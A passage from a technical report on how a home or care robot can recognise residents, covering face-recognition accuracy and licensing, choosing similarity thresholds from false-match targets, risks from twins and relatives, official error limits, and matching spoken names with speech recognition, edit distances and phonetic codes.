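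The models differ too, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much accuracy buffalo_s would lose on a robot. Freire-Obregón and colleagues used an older network and cropped the faces without aligning them. Their raw embeddings gave an EER of 14.76%, and compressing them from 2,048 numbers to 100 lowered it to 13.38%. Earlier work on the same recordings had EERs of 38% to 45%, not far from guessing. Freire-Obregón and colleagues credit the improvement to their careful choice of frames, but they also changed the network, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

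*A real-time and unsupervised face Re-Identification system* allows a fairer comparison because it tested one system on video from both a fixed camera and a moving robot. Accuracy was 99.45% on the fixed-camera clip and between 70% and 93% on four test clips from the robot. In the worst of these, the system assigned 21% of the faces to the wrong person. The fixed-camera clip was easier partly because it showed only two people, but the researchers also cite its clearer faces and steadier light.

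Newer models have narrowed the gap between benchmark accuracy and accuracy on a robot, but they haven't closed it. In *Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction*, Fonseka, Bandara and colleagues (2026) used an ArcFace model. They quote 99.83% accuracy on the LFW benchmark for this type of model, but with up to four people in front of the robot, their whole system was right 89.7% of the time, even though it ignored faces more than 135 cm away. Most errors came when people moved quickly, blocked one another or stood in poor light.

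*HARMONI* (Malécot, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result for a care-home robot that uses buffalo_l, a larger relative of buffalo_s. The robot retrieved the right person's profile with 97.9% accuracy by combining results from many frames of each video. However, the test had only 45 videos of six people, and the caption of the results table gives the accuracy as 80%.

A current model with a few seconds of video from a well-lit room should do much better than the AveRobot figure, but it is still unlikely to match its own LFW score. The InsightFace project considers LFW useful only as a sanity check, since nearly every modern model does well on it. The most useful test is to run the chosen model on recordings from the robot's own camera, made both at noon and in the evening, of people who walk about and look away.

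### Check the licence before building a product

InsightFace's code has an MIT licence, which allows commercial use, but its open models, including buffalo_s and buffalo_l, are licensed for non-commercial research only. This restriction also covers copies that the software downloads automatically. A university team can use the models in a prototype, but a manufacturer that ships the same prototype needs either a different model or a paid licence from InsightFace for the same one (*Face Recognition Model Licensing*).

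Other models have licences that allow commercial use. UniFace, a software library that works with models from many projects, lists AdaFace under an MIT licence and EdgeFace under BSD-3-Clause, but also includes a warning that training data can carry its own restrictions. For example, InsightFace allows only non-commercial research with MS1M-V2, a large set of face photos, and with models trained on it. The detector needs the same check, because many popular detectors were trained on WIDER FACE, a dataset its publishers released for non-commercial research.

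## Choosing the face-similarity threshold

Once a builder has a model they are allowed to use, they must decide how high the similarity score must be before the robot treats two faces as the same person. No model has a single correct threshold. In *Face Recognition*, a talk on the state of the technology, NIST scientist Grother (2026) describes the threshold as something the system's owner sets to implement a policy. In a home, that policy depends mostly on which mistake the household would mind more.

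### Two overlapping sets of scores

Pairs of face pictures showing different people mostly score near zero, and pairs showing the same person mostly score much higher. In practice no threshold separates the two sets perfectly. Their scores overlap because a blurred picture of a resident can score lower against her own template than a lookalike's clear picture does.

The table uses invented similarity scores that follow bell curves. Scores for pictures of different people average 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and scores for pictures of the same person average 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

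| Threshold | False match rate (FMR) | False non-match rate (FNMR) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.7% | 0.04% |
| 0.3 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.4 | 0.02% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.0003% | 20% |

The equal error rate (EER) in this example is 0.6%, at a threshold of 0.3. Above that threshold, false matches soon become very rare, but the robot misses more and more pictures of people it knows. Real scores tend to have longer tails than bell curves, partly because some pairs of faces belong to relatives, so a builder has to measure the error rates rather than calculate them from averages.

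### Setting the threshold from a target error rate

The guide from InsightFace recommends choosing an acceptable FMR first and letting the data determine the threshold:

1. Collect pairs of pictures like those the robot will take, and divide them into a validation set and a test set. It is best to put different people in each.
2. Fix a target FMR, such as 0.1%.
3. Score the validation pairs that show different people, and find the score that only the target share of them reach. With 10,000 pairs and a target of 0.1%, this is the tenth-highest score.
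4. Freeze that threshold, then measure the FNMR on the test set. Report both rates together, since either one means little alone.

A builder who chooses the threshold on the test set will overestimate how well the system works. The same thing happens more slowly if they keep adjusting the system after each test.

InsightFace also advises builders to treat the model, the picture preparation and the threshold as one release, because a change to the model or the preparation shifts the scores. It recommends measuring the FMR again on fresh pictures at least every quarter. The maker of a home robot could do this with paid volunteers to avoid collecting pictures from customers' homes.

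### Why published thresholds range from 0.20 to 0.5

Library-Mutsumi, the publisher of the Hugging Face tests, recommends a threshold of about 0.20 for buffalo_s, the small model in SUMMER. This is the value that maximises the F1 score across four photo benchmarks:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Here *TP* is the number of correct matches, *FP* false matches and *FN* missed matches. F1 therefore weights false and missed matches equally. The best threshold also depends on the photos, and ranges from 0.18 to 0.23 on the separate benchmarks.

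InsightFace gives a typical range of 0.30 to 0.45 for its models at a false match rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. These thresholds are higher because they are set to meet a strict limit on false matches, even if that means missing some true ones. Kang and colleagues set SUMMER's threshold higher still, at 0.5, without explaining why.

If 0.5 refers to cosine similarity, it errs towards false rejects. Its FMR for clear photos of unrelated people is probably below 1 in 100,000, but it will reject some poor pictures of residents that a lower threshold would accept. False rejects are the right error to prefer for a robot that repeats private conversations. The resident's sister, who scored 0.42 in the earlier example, would pass at 0.20 and at most of InsightFace's range, but not at 0.5. However, SUMMER may create a duplicate profile when it fails to recognise someone.

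A threshold that works on clear pictures can reject most poor pictures of enrolled people. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* tested a different face model at a fixed threshold of 0.495, chosen on clear police photos. At that threshold, the system accepted 99.8% of clear pictures of enrolled people. When the researchers shrank the new pictures to 18 by 18 pixels and enlarged them again, it accepted 33%, and at 14 by 14 pixels only 0.9%. The best threshold fell from 0.495 for clear pictures to 0.373 at 18 by 18 pixels and 0.322 at 14 by 14.

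The 18-pixel faces had about six pixels between the eyes. A camera with an image 640 pixels wide and a 60° field of view would capture about that much detail from someone six metres away. Most conversations with a robot take place much closer, but the robot may first see a person from across a large room.

Lowering the threshold for distant faces would be risky, because Grother shows that very small pictures and turned heads can also raise the similarity scores between different people. This did not happen in the *Rank-1 Identity Consensus* tests, where the fixed threshold rejected practically every degraded picture of a stranger, so the effect may depend on the algorithm and the kind of picture. It is safer for the robot to wait until the person comes closer and faces the camera.

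### From one comparison to a household

In a single comparison, a stranger's chance of avoiding a false match is 1 − FMR. If *N* people are enrolled and the comparisons are independent, the chance of avoiding a false match in all of them is (1 − FMR)^*N*. The chance of at least one false match is therefore 1 − (1 − FMR)^*N*, the formula given earlier.

With four people enrolled and a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%, the chance that the robot mistakes a stranger for one of them is 1 − 0.999⁴, or 0.4%. With an FMR of 13.38%, the best error rate Freire-Obregón and colleagues got from faces alone, the chance is 44%.

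The formula assumes that comparisons are independent and all have the same chance of a false match, which isn't quite true in a family. A visitor who looks like one resident is more likely to look like that resident's brother too, so false matches tend to cluster on a few visitors. For a given average FMR, this usually means that a smaller share of visitors falsely match any resident than the formula predicts. But a visitor who resembles a resident may match on nearly every visit.

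Video adds more comparisons. If the robot checks 30 frames of a visitor against four templates and accepts any single match, it makes 120 comparisons. At an FMR of 0.1%, the formula gives an 11% chance of a false match. The true chance is probably lower because neighbouring frames are so similar, but the risk is still a good reason to require agreement between several frames.

### Weighing the two errors

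In this example, a home has four enrolled residents, and its robot has 1,000 encounters, 950 with residents and 50 with visitors. The error rates below are illustrative.

| Setting | Visitors mistaken for residents | Residents not recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Looser: FMR 0.1%, FNMR 2% | 50 × 0.4% = 0.2 | 950 × 2% = 19 |
| Stricter: FMR 0.001%, FNMR 10% | 50 × 0.004% = 0.002 | 950 × 10% = 95 |

The stricter setting prevents about 0.198 false accepts and causes 76 more false rejects. That is about 384 extra false rejects for each false accept prevented, so the stricter setting is worthwhile only if one false accept does more harm than about 384 false rejects.

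A false accept does little harm if the robot only remembers people's favourite tea. It might be harmful if the robot could reveal test results, but that robot should ask for a PIN anyway. Failing to recognise residents in one encounter out of ten would be tiresome.

The best threshold also depends on how many encounters are with visitors. If half of the 1,000 encounters were with visitors, the break-even point would fall from 384 false rejects to about 20. The case for a strict threshold is therefore much stronger for a reception robot than for a robot in a home with few guests.

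The table leaves out cases where the robot mistakes one resident for another. A resident's own template normally scores highest, so these mix-ups mainly happen when its score falls below the threshold and another resident's passes. At the looser setting, this would happen about 0.06 times in 950 encounters (950 × 2% × 0.3%) if the residents were unrelated, but most households can't assume that.

A better model can reduce both false matches and missed matches, while moving the threshold only trades one for the other. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 on IJB-C, a harder benchmark than LFW, InsightFace's small models miss roughly 7% to 10% of true matches, and the larger model in buffalo_l misses about 2.5% to 4%. If the robot has enough computing power for the larger model, switching to it is likely to help more than adjusting the threshold.

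### Relatives and twins

Published false match rates mostly describe unrelated people. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022) tested algorithms on 5,938 images of 698 pairs of twins, some from festivals for twins and some from US immigration checks. They set each algorithm's threshold to give a false match rate of 0.01% for people of the same sex in ordinary police photos, then compared the twins in each pair.

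The results for five of the most accurate algorithms on the festival photos were:

| Pair | False match rate (FMR) |
|---|---|
| Unrelated people of the same sex | 0.01% |
| Fraternal twins of different sexes | 3% to 16% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78% to 85% |
| Identical twins | over 99% |

A threshold high enough to separate identical twins would also reject most genuine matches, because the twins scored almost as high against each other as a person did against their own earlier photo. Algorithms that did better on ordinary photos were no better at separating same-sex twins. Hanaoka and colleagues suggest that skin texture might help, but many face networks shrink pictures so much that this detail disappears.

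The figures for fraternal twins are less certain than those for identical twins, who made up about 90% of the festival images. The fraternal-twin figures also don't directly apply to other siblings, whose images the researchers left out. Siblings share as many genes as fraternal twins, but their age difference probably makes them easier to tell apart. In 2026, Grother still listed twins and siblings among the causes of high scores between different people. Apple puts the chance of a random person unlocking someone's phone with Face ID at less than 1 in 1,000,000, but warns that the chance is higher for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13.

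A few visits by a relative can cause more false accepts than all other visits combined. Suppose ten of the 50 visitor encounters are with a resident's sister, and she matches the resident's template 20% of the time. She would cause two false accepts, ten times the number expected from all 50 encounters at the looser setting.

During enrolment, the robot should compare each new template with the existing ones and warn the household if two people score close to the threshold. It should ask those two for a name, card or PIN instead of relying on their faces. This won't stop the robot from mistaking a twin who never enrols for a resident, so a household that expects such a visitor should turn off face-only recognition for that resident.

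### Why a household can't test its own false match rate

Rare errors need large tests. If the true FMR is *p*, the chance of seeing no false matches in *n* independent comparisons is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the "rule of three", a test with no errors in 3,000 comparisons shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%, but not that it is zero.

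A family of four with ten pictures each provides 600 comparisons between different people. If there are no false matches, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5% on the FMR, which is five times the FMR of the looser setting. The evidence is much weaker than this limit suggests, because the 600 comparisons involve only six pairs of people. Counting each pair once gives an exact upper limit of 39%. The test also includes no strangers, the people the robot most needs to reject.

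LFW, a standard benchmark, is too small to test an FMR of 0.01% reliably. Marshalkin (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether age-estimation software processes biometric data, notes that LFW has only 3,000 pairs of different people. At that FMR, a system would wrongly match fewer than one pair on average, so Marshalkin bases the main results on an FMR of 1%.

The table shows how many comparisons a test needs if it finds no false matches, and how many people are needed to provide them, counting each pair once. These are minimums, because pairs that share a person are not fully independent.

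| FMR to demonstrate | Comparisons (3/FMR) | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 78 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 246 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 | 776 |

InsightFace recommends at least 10/FMR comparisons, where FMR is the false match rate. This should produce about ten false matches, which gives a better estimate of the rate than a smaller test would. The manufacturer has to run this test, preferably with the robot's own camera.

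A household can test for false rejects much more easily. If four residents each approach the robot 50 times, at different times of day and with and without glasses, and it recognises them in all 200 trials, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the false-reject rate. This limit is rough because some people are harder to recognise than others, but the test would quickly reveal a threshold that is far too strict for the living room.

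### Official limits

Public bodies and industry groups set error limits for some uses of face recognition. NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, apply to US federal services. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, certifies biometric login devices. The EU's Entry/Exit System records non-EU travellers at the border. The table uses the limits that Marshalkin lists, and its last column applies the household formula to them.

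| Standard | Highest FMR | FNMR | Chance that a stranger matches one of four people |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-63-4 | 0.01%, mandatory | below 5%, recommended | 0.04% |
| FIDO | 0.01% | below 5% | 0.04% |
| EU Entry/Exit System | 0.05%, mandatory | below 1%, mandatory | 0.2% |

The EU allows five times as many false matches as NIST but far fewer missed matches. This makes sense at a busy border, where an officer may have to deal with every missed match.

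According to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*, NIST tightened its required FMR from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 because the technology had improved, which also brought the requirement closer to FIDO's limit. The FIDO Alliance, by contrast, loosened its limit on missed matches from 3% in a 2017 draft to 5% in 2020, according to the revision history in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

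FIDO's figures are not quite comparable with the others because the FIDO Alliance defines its error rates for a whole login attempt, which can include several tries. This makes them closer to this report's false accepts and false rejects than to error rates for single comparisons. FIDO also requires a laboratory to show with 80% confidence that a product is within the limits. The minimum test group of 245 people, introduced in a 2017 draft, gives 29,890 pairs, almost exactly the number needed to demonstrate an FMR of 0.01% under the rule of three.

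All three sets of limits are for verification, usually of a person facing a camera, and none was written for a robot that looks around a living room. An FMR of 0.01% is still a sensible target for a home, and would give 0.02 false accepts in the example with 50 visitor encounters. To keep a stranger's chance of matching any of four residents at 0.01%, the builder would need an FMR of 0.0025%.

### How accurate the best algorithms are now

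NIST regularly tests face-recognition algorithms that companies and universities submit. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes the March 2026 verification results, which covered more than 350 algorithms. NIST sets a default false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, a hundred times stricter than its own guidelines require. At that rate, the algorithm in 112th place on border photos missed only 1.08% of true matches. The leaders included QazSmartVision, Paravision and Innovatrics.

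If a robot could achieve the same rates, the example household would have about 0.0002 false accepts and ten false rejects in 1,000 encounters, which is better than either setting in the earlier table. A robot's pictures will usually be worse than those from a border desk, but the result suggests that much of the error in home robots comes from small free models and poor pictures rather than from a limit of the technology.

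Searches of very large databases have also improved. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier of biometric systems to governments, announced in August that it came first in most of NIST's latest identification tests, including a search among 12 million people. It says its errors in matching visa and border photos fell by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. The announcement doesn't include error rates, so the improvement could be large in absolute terms or a small change to an already very low rate.

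In an example from Grother, NIST enrolled Grother's 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people and searched for it with ten algorithms. Searches using pictures taken from the side, from steep angles and 17 years later still ranked the portrait first, with a high score. The remaining errors mostly involve very poor pictures, injuries, children and long gaps between photos.

Age is the most relevant of these for a family. In tests of a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm, searches ten years after enrolment missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys enrolled in their early teens. Recognition was most accurate for people enrolled between 30 and 60. These figures support replacing teenagers' templates regularly, but they don't show how soon errors rise. Error rates also vary between groups of people at the same threshold, so one overall figure can hide a poor result for a particular household.

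### Replacing the score with agreement between networks

*Rank-1 Identity Consensus* proposes a threshold-free way to decide whether someone is enrolled. Ten separately trained networks each search for the closest enrolled person. If all ten choose the same person, the system accepts the match. Otherwise, it treats the face as unknown. The reasoning is that the networks should all find the right match for an enrolled person but pick different lookalikes for a stranger, who has no true match.

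The researchers tested this on police photos of Black men, with 2,500 to 12,926 people enrolled. They compared it with the fixed threshold of 0.495 and with an ideal threshold, which they chose again for each set of conditions using the correct answers. No real system could choose its threshold that way, because it would have to know who was enrolled before deciding.

| Pictures | Method | Enrolled people accepted | Strangers rejected |
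|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Agreement of ten networks | about 100% | 92% to 94% |
| Clear | Ideal threshold | over 99% | over 99% |
| 14 by 14 pixels | Agreement of ten networks | 28% to 46% | 97% to 98% |
| 14 by 14 pixels | Ideal threshold | 63% to 72% | 62% to 72% |

On the worst pictures, agreement was about as accurate overall as the ideal threshold and made fewer of the mistakes that matter most for a robot that stores private memories. When it accepted an enrolled person, it named them correctly at least 97% of the time, compared with 66% to 84% for the ideal threshold. On clear pictures it did worse, accepting 6% to 8% of strangers. That is far too many for a home, where the looser setting in the earlier example accepts 0.4%.

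The method is also likely to work less well with few people enrolled. On clear pictures, it rejected 93.9% of strangers with 12,500 people enrolled but 91.7% with 2,500. With only one person enrolled, all ten networks would match every face to that person, so the robot would accept every stranger. With four people enrolled, the networks may often match a stranger to the same resident, especially since the ten tested shared the same design and training photos.

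A manufacturer could perhaps add several thousand faces of consenting volunteers as decoys, so that a visitor's closest match would usually be a decoy rather than a resident. Nobody has tested this in a home, and running ten large networks would take a lot of computing power for a small robot. For now, agreement between two or three networks makes more sense as an extra check on a face that has already passed the threshold.

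## Matching a spoken name to a stored one

If a person says their name, the robot has a second clue to who they are. Speech recognition software first has to turn the speech into text. The robot then picks out the name and compares its spelling with each stored name. Many mistakes start with the speech recognition.

### How often speech recognition gets names wrong

Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven current systems on 106 English messages read aloud by one person. The messages contained 183 words from the names of people, products and apps. With default settings, the best system transcribed 93% of these words correctly and the worst 81%. Most systems did slightly better on other words, but only one had a gap too large to be explained by chance.

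Those recordings came from a microphone near the speaker, mostly in a quiet room. Mansoor and colleagues also used recordings made with a distant microphone while several people talked in the background, which is closer to a robot's situation at a family party. The word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words divided by words spoken) for these recordings ranged from 39% to 95%.

Ray and Barres (2026), in *τ-Elicitation*, set a stricter test for voice agents from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The agents had to record a caller's details exactly in three versions of the same task: an ordinary call, a noisy one and one with interruptions. They managed this for only 30% of personal names. Half the names were deliberately hard, and the callers were simulated, with synthetic voices, so the figure doesn't predict how often a home robot would fail. But an agent that received the answers as text passed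 all 200 tasks, which suggests that the difficulty was in hearing the details and correcting mistakes.

### Whose names it gets wrong

The errors depend heavily on the name. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) tested short recordings of African-accented English full of African names. General commercial systems had word error rates of 60% to 85%, while a model that the researchers' own company built for African speech had 12%. The commercial systems date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but the gap suggests that the general systems were trained on too few examples of these names, not that the names are inherently hard to recognise.

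Olatunji, Afonja and colleagues (2023) report in *AfriNames* that, from the same recording of the Nigerian name Chiamaka, Amazon's system wrote "she america" and OpenAI's Whisper wrote "shiamaka". They suspect that commercial systems use a language model to replace unlikely words with more likely ones, which is especially damaging to rare names.

Many Chinese characters share a sound in Mandarin, so a system can recognise the sounds of a name correctly and still write the wrong characters. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ContextASR-Bench*, used synthetic conversations about films that contained many names of actors and fictional characters. Whisper missed 35% of the names in English and 62% in Mandarin. Kimi-Audio, which is built on a large language model, missed 18% and 28%. It may have had an advantage in this test, because its training data probably included text about famous actors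 but not about the family using the robot.

The speaker's accent also affects recognition. Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, found that 15 speech models got an average of 44% of spoken US street names wrong. Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), which describes the San Francisco recordings from this research, gives an average error rate of 39%. Accuracy was 64% for people whose main language was English and 46% for others. Some of these streets, such as Cesar Chavez, are named after people, but people may say their own names more clearly than they say street names.

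A name that is also an ordinary word can be hard to recognise, even in a correct transcript. *Behind the Mask* (2022) tested software that finds and hides names in text. The software missed 42% of first names that had another meaning and 24% of those that didn't. It missed Blessing much more often than Joy. A robot looking for the name in "I'm Blessing" could make the same mistake, although current language models probably make it less often.

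### Counting the edits

Once the robot has a name as text, it needs to measure how closely the spelling matches a stored name. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of letters that must be added, removed or replaced to turn one name into the other.

The table shows how to calculate the distance from Jon to John. Each cell gives the distance between the letters of Jon down to that row and the letters of John across to that column.

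| | (nothing) | J | o | h | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(nothing)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **J** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **o** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **n** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row and column count the letters to add or remove when one side is empty. Every other cell is the smallest of three numbers:

- the cell above plus 1 (remove a letter)
- the cell to the left plus 1 (add a letter)
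- the cell diagonally above and to the left, plus 1 if the two letters differ (replace a letter) or plus 0 if they are the same

The last cell compares n with n, so it copies the 1 diagonally above it. The distance is 1, because adding an h turns Jon into John.

### Two scores called a ratio

One edit matters more in a short name than in a long one, so software usually converts the distance into a score from 0 to 1. At least two different scores go by the name "Levenshtein ratio". The first divides the distance *d* by the length of the longer name:

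1 − *d* / (length of the longer name)

For Jon and John, this gives 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

The second is the ratio in Python's widely used Levenshtein package. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of letters that appears in both names in the same order, with or without other letters in between:

2 × (length of the longest common subsequence) / (total length of both names)

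Jon and John have seven letters in total and share J, o and n, so the score is 2 × 3 / 7 = 0.857. This version of the score counts replacing a letter as two edits, one removal and one addition.

SUMMER confirms a name that scores above 0.8 and asks a question if the score is between 0.6 and 0.8. It would ask about Jon with the first formula and confirm the name with the second. Kang and colleagues don't say which formula they used, so a builder who copies the 0.8 threshold could end up with a system that behaves differently.

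The table shows the scores both formulas give for six pairs of names, and the result of applying SUMMER's rules to the Python score. Siobhan is an Irish name that sounds roughly like "Shivawn".

| Names | Same person? | First formula | Python ratio | Result with the Python ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jon / John | Yes, if misspelt | 0.75 | 0.857 | Confirmed |
| Daniel / Daniela | No | 0.857 | 0.923 | Confirmed |
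| Maria / Mario | No | 0.80 | 0.80 | Asks |
| Tim / Jim | No | 0.667 | 0.667 | Asks |
| Siobhan / Shivawn | Yes | 0.286 | 0.571 | Rejected |
| Mike / Michael | Yes | 0.429 | 0.545 | Rejected |

Daniel and Daniela is the most worrying pair, because the robot confirms the wrong person without asking. Paul and Paula score 0.889, as do Eric and Erica. Such pairs are quite likely in one family, since some parents name a daughter after her father or grandfather. Maria and Mario score 0.80, so the robot doesn't confirm them if the code requires a score above 0.8, but does if it accepts "0.8 or more".

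If both Daniel and Daniela are enrolled, the robot should choose the exact match. This doesn't help if Daniela is a visitor, or if speech recognition drops the final "a". A visitor who is also called Daniel scores a perfect 1, so an exact match shows only that the names are the same.

Some low scores come from careless preparation of the names. If the comparison is case-sensitive, "jon" scores 0.667 against "Jon". "Jose" scores 0.75 against "José", and "John" scores 0.571 against "John Smith". The software should ignore capitals and accents when it compares names, and store first names and surnames separately.

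### Why short names fare worse

Suppose speech recognition gets one letter wrong in a name of *n* letters. The two spellings have *n* − 1 letters in common, so the Python ratio is

2(*n* − 1) / 2*n* = 1 − 1/*n*

The first formula gives the same result. The score is above 0.8 only if *n* is at least six.

| Letters in the name | Score with one wrong letter | SUMMER's result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | Rejected |
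| 3 | 0.67 | Asks |
| 4 | 0.75 | Asks |
| 5 | 0.80 | Asks |
| 6 | 0.83 | Confirmed |
| 11 | 0.91 | Confirmed |

An 11-letter name with two wrong letters scores 0.82 and still passes. A missing letter lowers the Python ratio less than a wrong one does, so Jon passes as John, but different names such as Eva and Evan also match.

Short names such as Tim, Ann and Joe are common in English, but the problem is greater for Chinese and Vietnamese names written in Latin letters, such as Li, Wei, An and Vy. An English speech recogniser may also replace such a name with a familiar word that sounds the same. "Lee" scores 0.4 against Li and "Way" scores 0.33 against Wei, so the robot would reject both.

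Chinese names are even shorter when written in characters. One wrong character gives a score of 0.5 in a two-character name and 0.67 in a three-character name. SUMMER would reject the two-character name and ask about the three-character one, even if the wrong character was pronounced the same as the correct one.

The name-hiding software in *Behind the Mask* had a similar weakness. It missed names of six or seven letters least often, and shorter names more often the shorter they were. Among names of the same length, it missed Asian and Pacific Islander names more often than Hispanic or white ones.

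It makes sense for the robot to ask about short names, because one wrong letter can turn Tim into Jim. But people with short names then have to answer the same question repeatedly. People with long names may be asked too, because speech recognition can make many errors in an unfamiliar name. Whisper's transcription "shiamaka" scores 0.875 against Chiamaka and passes, but Amazon's "she america" scores 0.42.

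### Comparing names by sound

Phonetic codes give the same code to names that sound alike. Soundex, which is more than a century old, keeps the first letter of a name and drops every vowel, h, w and y after it. It then replaces the remaining consonants with digits, using the same digit for similar sounds, and adds zeros if there are fewer than three.

Jaro-Winkler compares spellings, but gives extra credit for a shared beginning. Let *m* be the number of letters that match in roughly the same place, and *t* half the number of those that are out of order. For names of lengths *a* and *b* that share their first *p* letters (counting at most four), the score is

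*J* + 0.1*p*(1 − *J*), where *J* = (*m*/*a* + *m*/*b* + (*m* − *t*)/*m*) / 3

For Jon and John, *J* is (3/3 + 3/4 + 3/3) / 3 = 0.917. The shared "Jo" raises the score to 0.93.

| Names | Same person? | Soundex codes | Jaro-Winkler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon / John | Yes, if misspelt | J500, J500 | 0.93 |
| Daniel / Daniela | No | D540, D540 | 0.97 |
| Maria / Mario | No | M600, M600 | 0.92 |
| Tim / Jim | No | T500, J500 | 0.78 |
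| Siobhan / Shivawn | Yes | S150, S150 | 0.74 |
| Mike / Michael | Yes | M200, M240 | 0.78 |

Soundex matches Siobhan with Shivawn, which neither ratio could do. But it can't tell Daniel from Daniela or Maria from Mario, and it gives Jim, Jane and Joanna the same code. It also always keeps the first letter, so Chiamaka and "shiamaka" get different codes.

Jaro-Winkler doesn't help with these pairs, because it scores all three pairs of different people's names higher than Siobhan and Shivawn. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) used it to match voter records, with cut-offs of 0.94 and 0.88. Daniel and Daniela would pass the higher cut-off. The record-matching software also compared birth years, so it didn't rely on the name alone.

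*How Does That Sound?* (2020) tested phonetic codes and spelling measures on finding related names. The best phonetic code found 22% of them on average, and the spelling measures found about 18%. A household has far fewer names to confuse, but these results are too weak for either method to confirm who someone is by itself. The robot should instead use a phonetic match to choose whom to ask about.

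### Storing nicknames and misspellings

Comparing letters cannot reliably connect Peggy with Margaret. A general list of nicknames can, but many nicknames are short for more than one name, as Sam is for Samuel and Samantha. It is simpler to ask each person at enrolment what else people call them.

To handle misheard names, the robot can store the spellings its speech recognition produces when a person says their name several times during enrolment. If the software usually writes Siobhan as "Shivawn", that spelling becomes an alias for her. The robot doesn't need to keep the recordings, but it should collect new aliases whenever the speech recognition software changes. It should also refuse an alias that is another resident's name.

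With good aliases, a home robot could accept a name only if the text exactly matched a stored name or alias, and ask about anything close. Daniela would no longer pass as Daniel unless the speech recognition dropped her final "a". If the software produced an unfamiliar spelling in one conversation out of ten, residents would have to answer one extra question every ten conversations, which seems reasonable for a robot that repeats private information. This suggestion is untested.

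### Names in more than one script

A name in Urdu script shares no letters with the same name in Latin script, so both ratios are 0. The robot may get the wrong script even if the household has chosen a language. In Mansoor and colleagues' test of 20 Urdu recordings, one system wrote 17 mostly in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, although Urdu was selected. Another, which had no Urdu setting, wrote 19 in Latin letters.

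The robot can convert both names to one script before comparing them, but a name can often be spelled more than one way in that script. Mohammed and Muhammad score 0.75 with the Python ratio, and Yusuf and Youssef score 0.667, so SUMMER would ask about both. *LASER* (2025), a method for scoring transcripts in Indian languages, prompts a language model to accept small differences in names, such as "preya" for "priya". For a resident, storing the family's spellings as aliases is safer.

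### Using a list of names or a language model

Many speech recognisers accept a list of words to expect, and a robot could supply the names of everyone enrolled. *Contextual Biasing for ASR in Speech LLM with Common Word Cues* (2026) found that a list of 200 words cut the error rate on the listed words from 20.5% to 5.8%, with almost no effect on other words. The best reduction in *How to Recognize New Words* (Huber and Waibel, 2026) was 88%. However, speech models built on language models were sensitive to the order of the listed words and the number of irrelevant ones.

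A list of residents' names helps the robot recognise those names but could make mistakes about visitors more likely. If "Maria" is on the list, the robot may write "Maria" when a visitor says "Marie". In Wang and colleagues' test, giving Baichuan-Audio a list of the names in each recording cut the share of English names it missed from 23% to 4%. But the model sometimes repeated names from the list instead of transcribing the speech. A builder could run the recognition once with the list and once without, and have the robot check with the speaker when the results differ.

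A language model can also compare the names after transcription. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Fuzzy String Matching in Political Science*, Wang (2024) points out that measures based on spelling can't reliably link Chuck with Charles. Language models improved average precision, a measure of how well a method ranks correct matches, by up to 39%. Current models are much stronger, so they should handle common nicknames well.

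*MP-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents in group conversations, uses a language model to grade spoken answers. The model is instructed to treat "Caring" as Karen and "Lioh" as Leo. These pairs score only 0.545 and 0.571 with the Python ratio, so SUMMER would reject both. But the grader has a list of the twelve valid names, while a robot must also allow for a visitor whose name isn't on its list. A model that accepts "Caring" as Karen might also mistake a visitor called Karin for Karen. Letting the model suggest whom to ask about is therefore better than letting it confirm the match.

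### Asking for a spelling

Asking someone to spell their name is only a partial solution. Ray and Barres instructed their voice agents to ask for details, use spelling or read the details back, correct mistakes and get confirmation. Across all ten kinds of information, including names, this raised task completion by 14 to 31 percentage points in all three conditions. The agents still completed only 37% to 54% of tasks, and each call took 21 to 28 seconds longer.

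When the agents could choose what to do, they recorded 347 details wrongly at first. They corrected 35% of these when they both asked for a spelling and read the answer back, 24% with spelling alone, 26% with reading back alone and 10% with neither. These figures don't prove that doing both works best, because the agents may have used different methods for easier and harder mistakes.

The simulated callers always spelled correctly when asked, but real people may not. Many English letters, such as B, D and P, also sound alike. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes customer-service calls in which the system failed even after customers had spelled out their names.

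Typing avoids these errors, provided the person is willing to give a usable name. Spending an extra half-minute on this is reasonable during enrolment, but would soon become annoying at the start of every conversation. If the robot has no screen, the person could type the name on a phone, or the robot could read the letters back, as in "B for Bravo". After enrolment, the robot should need to ask for a spelling only when it meets someone new.

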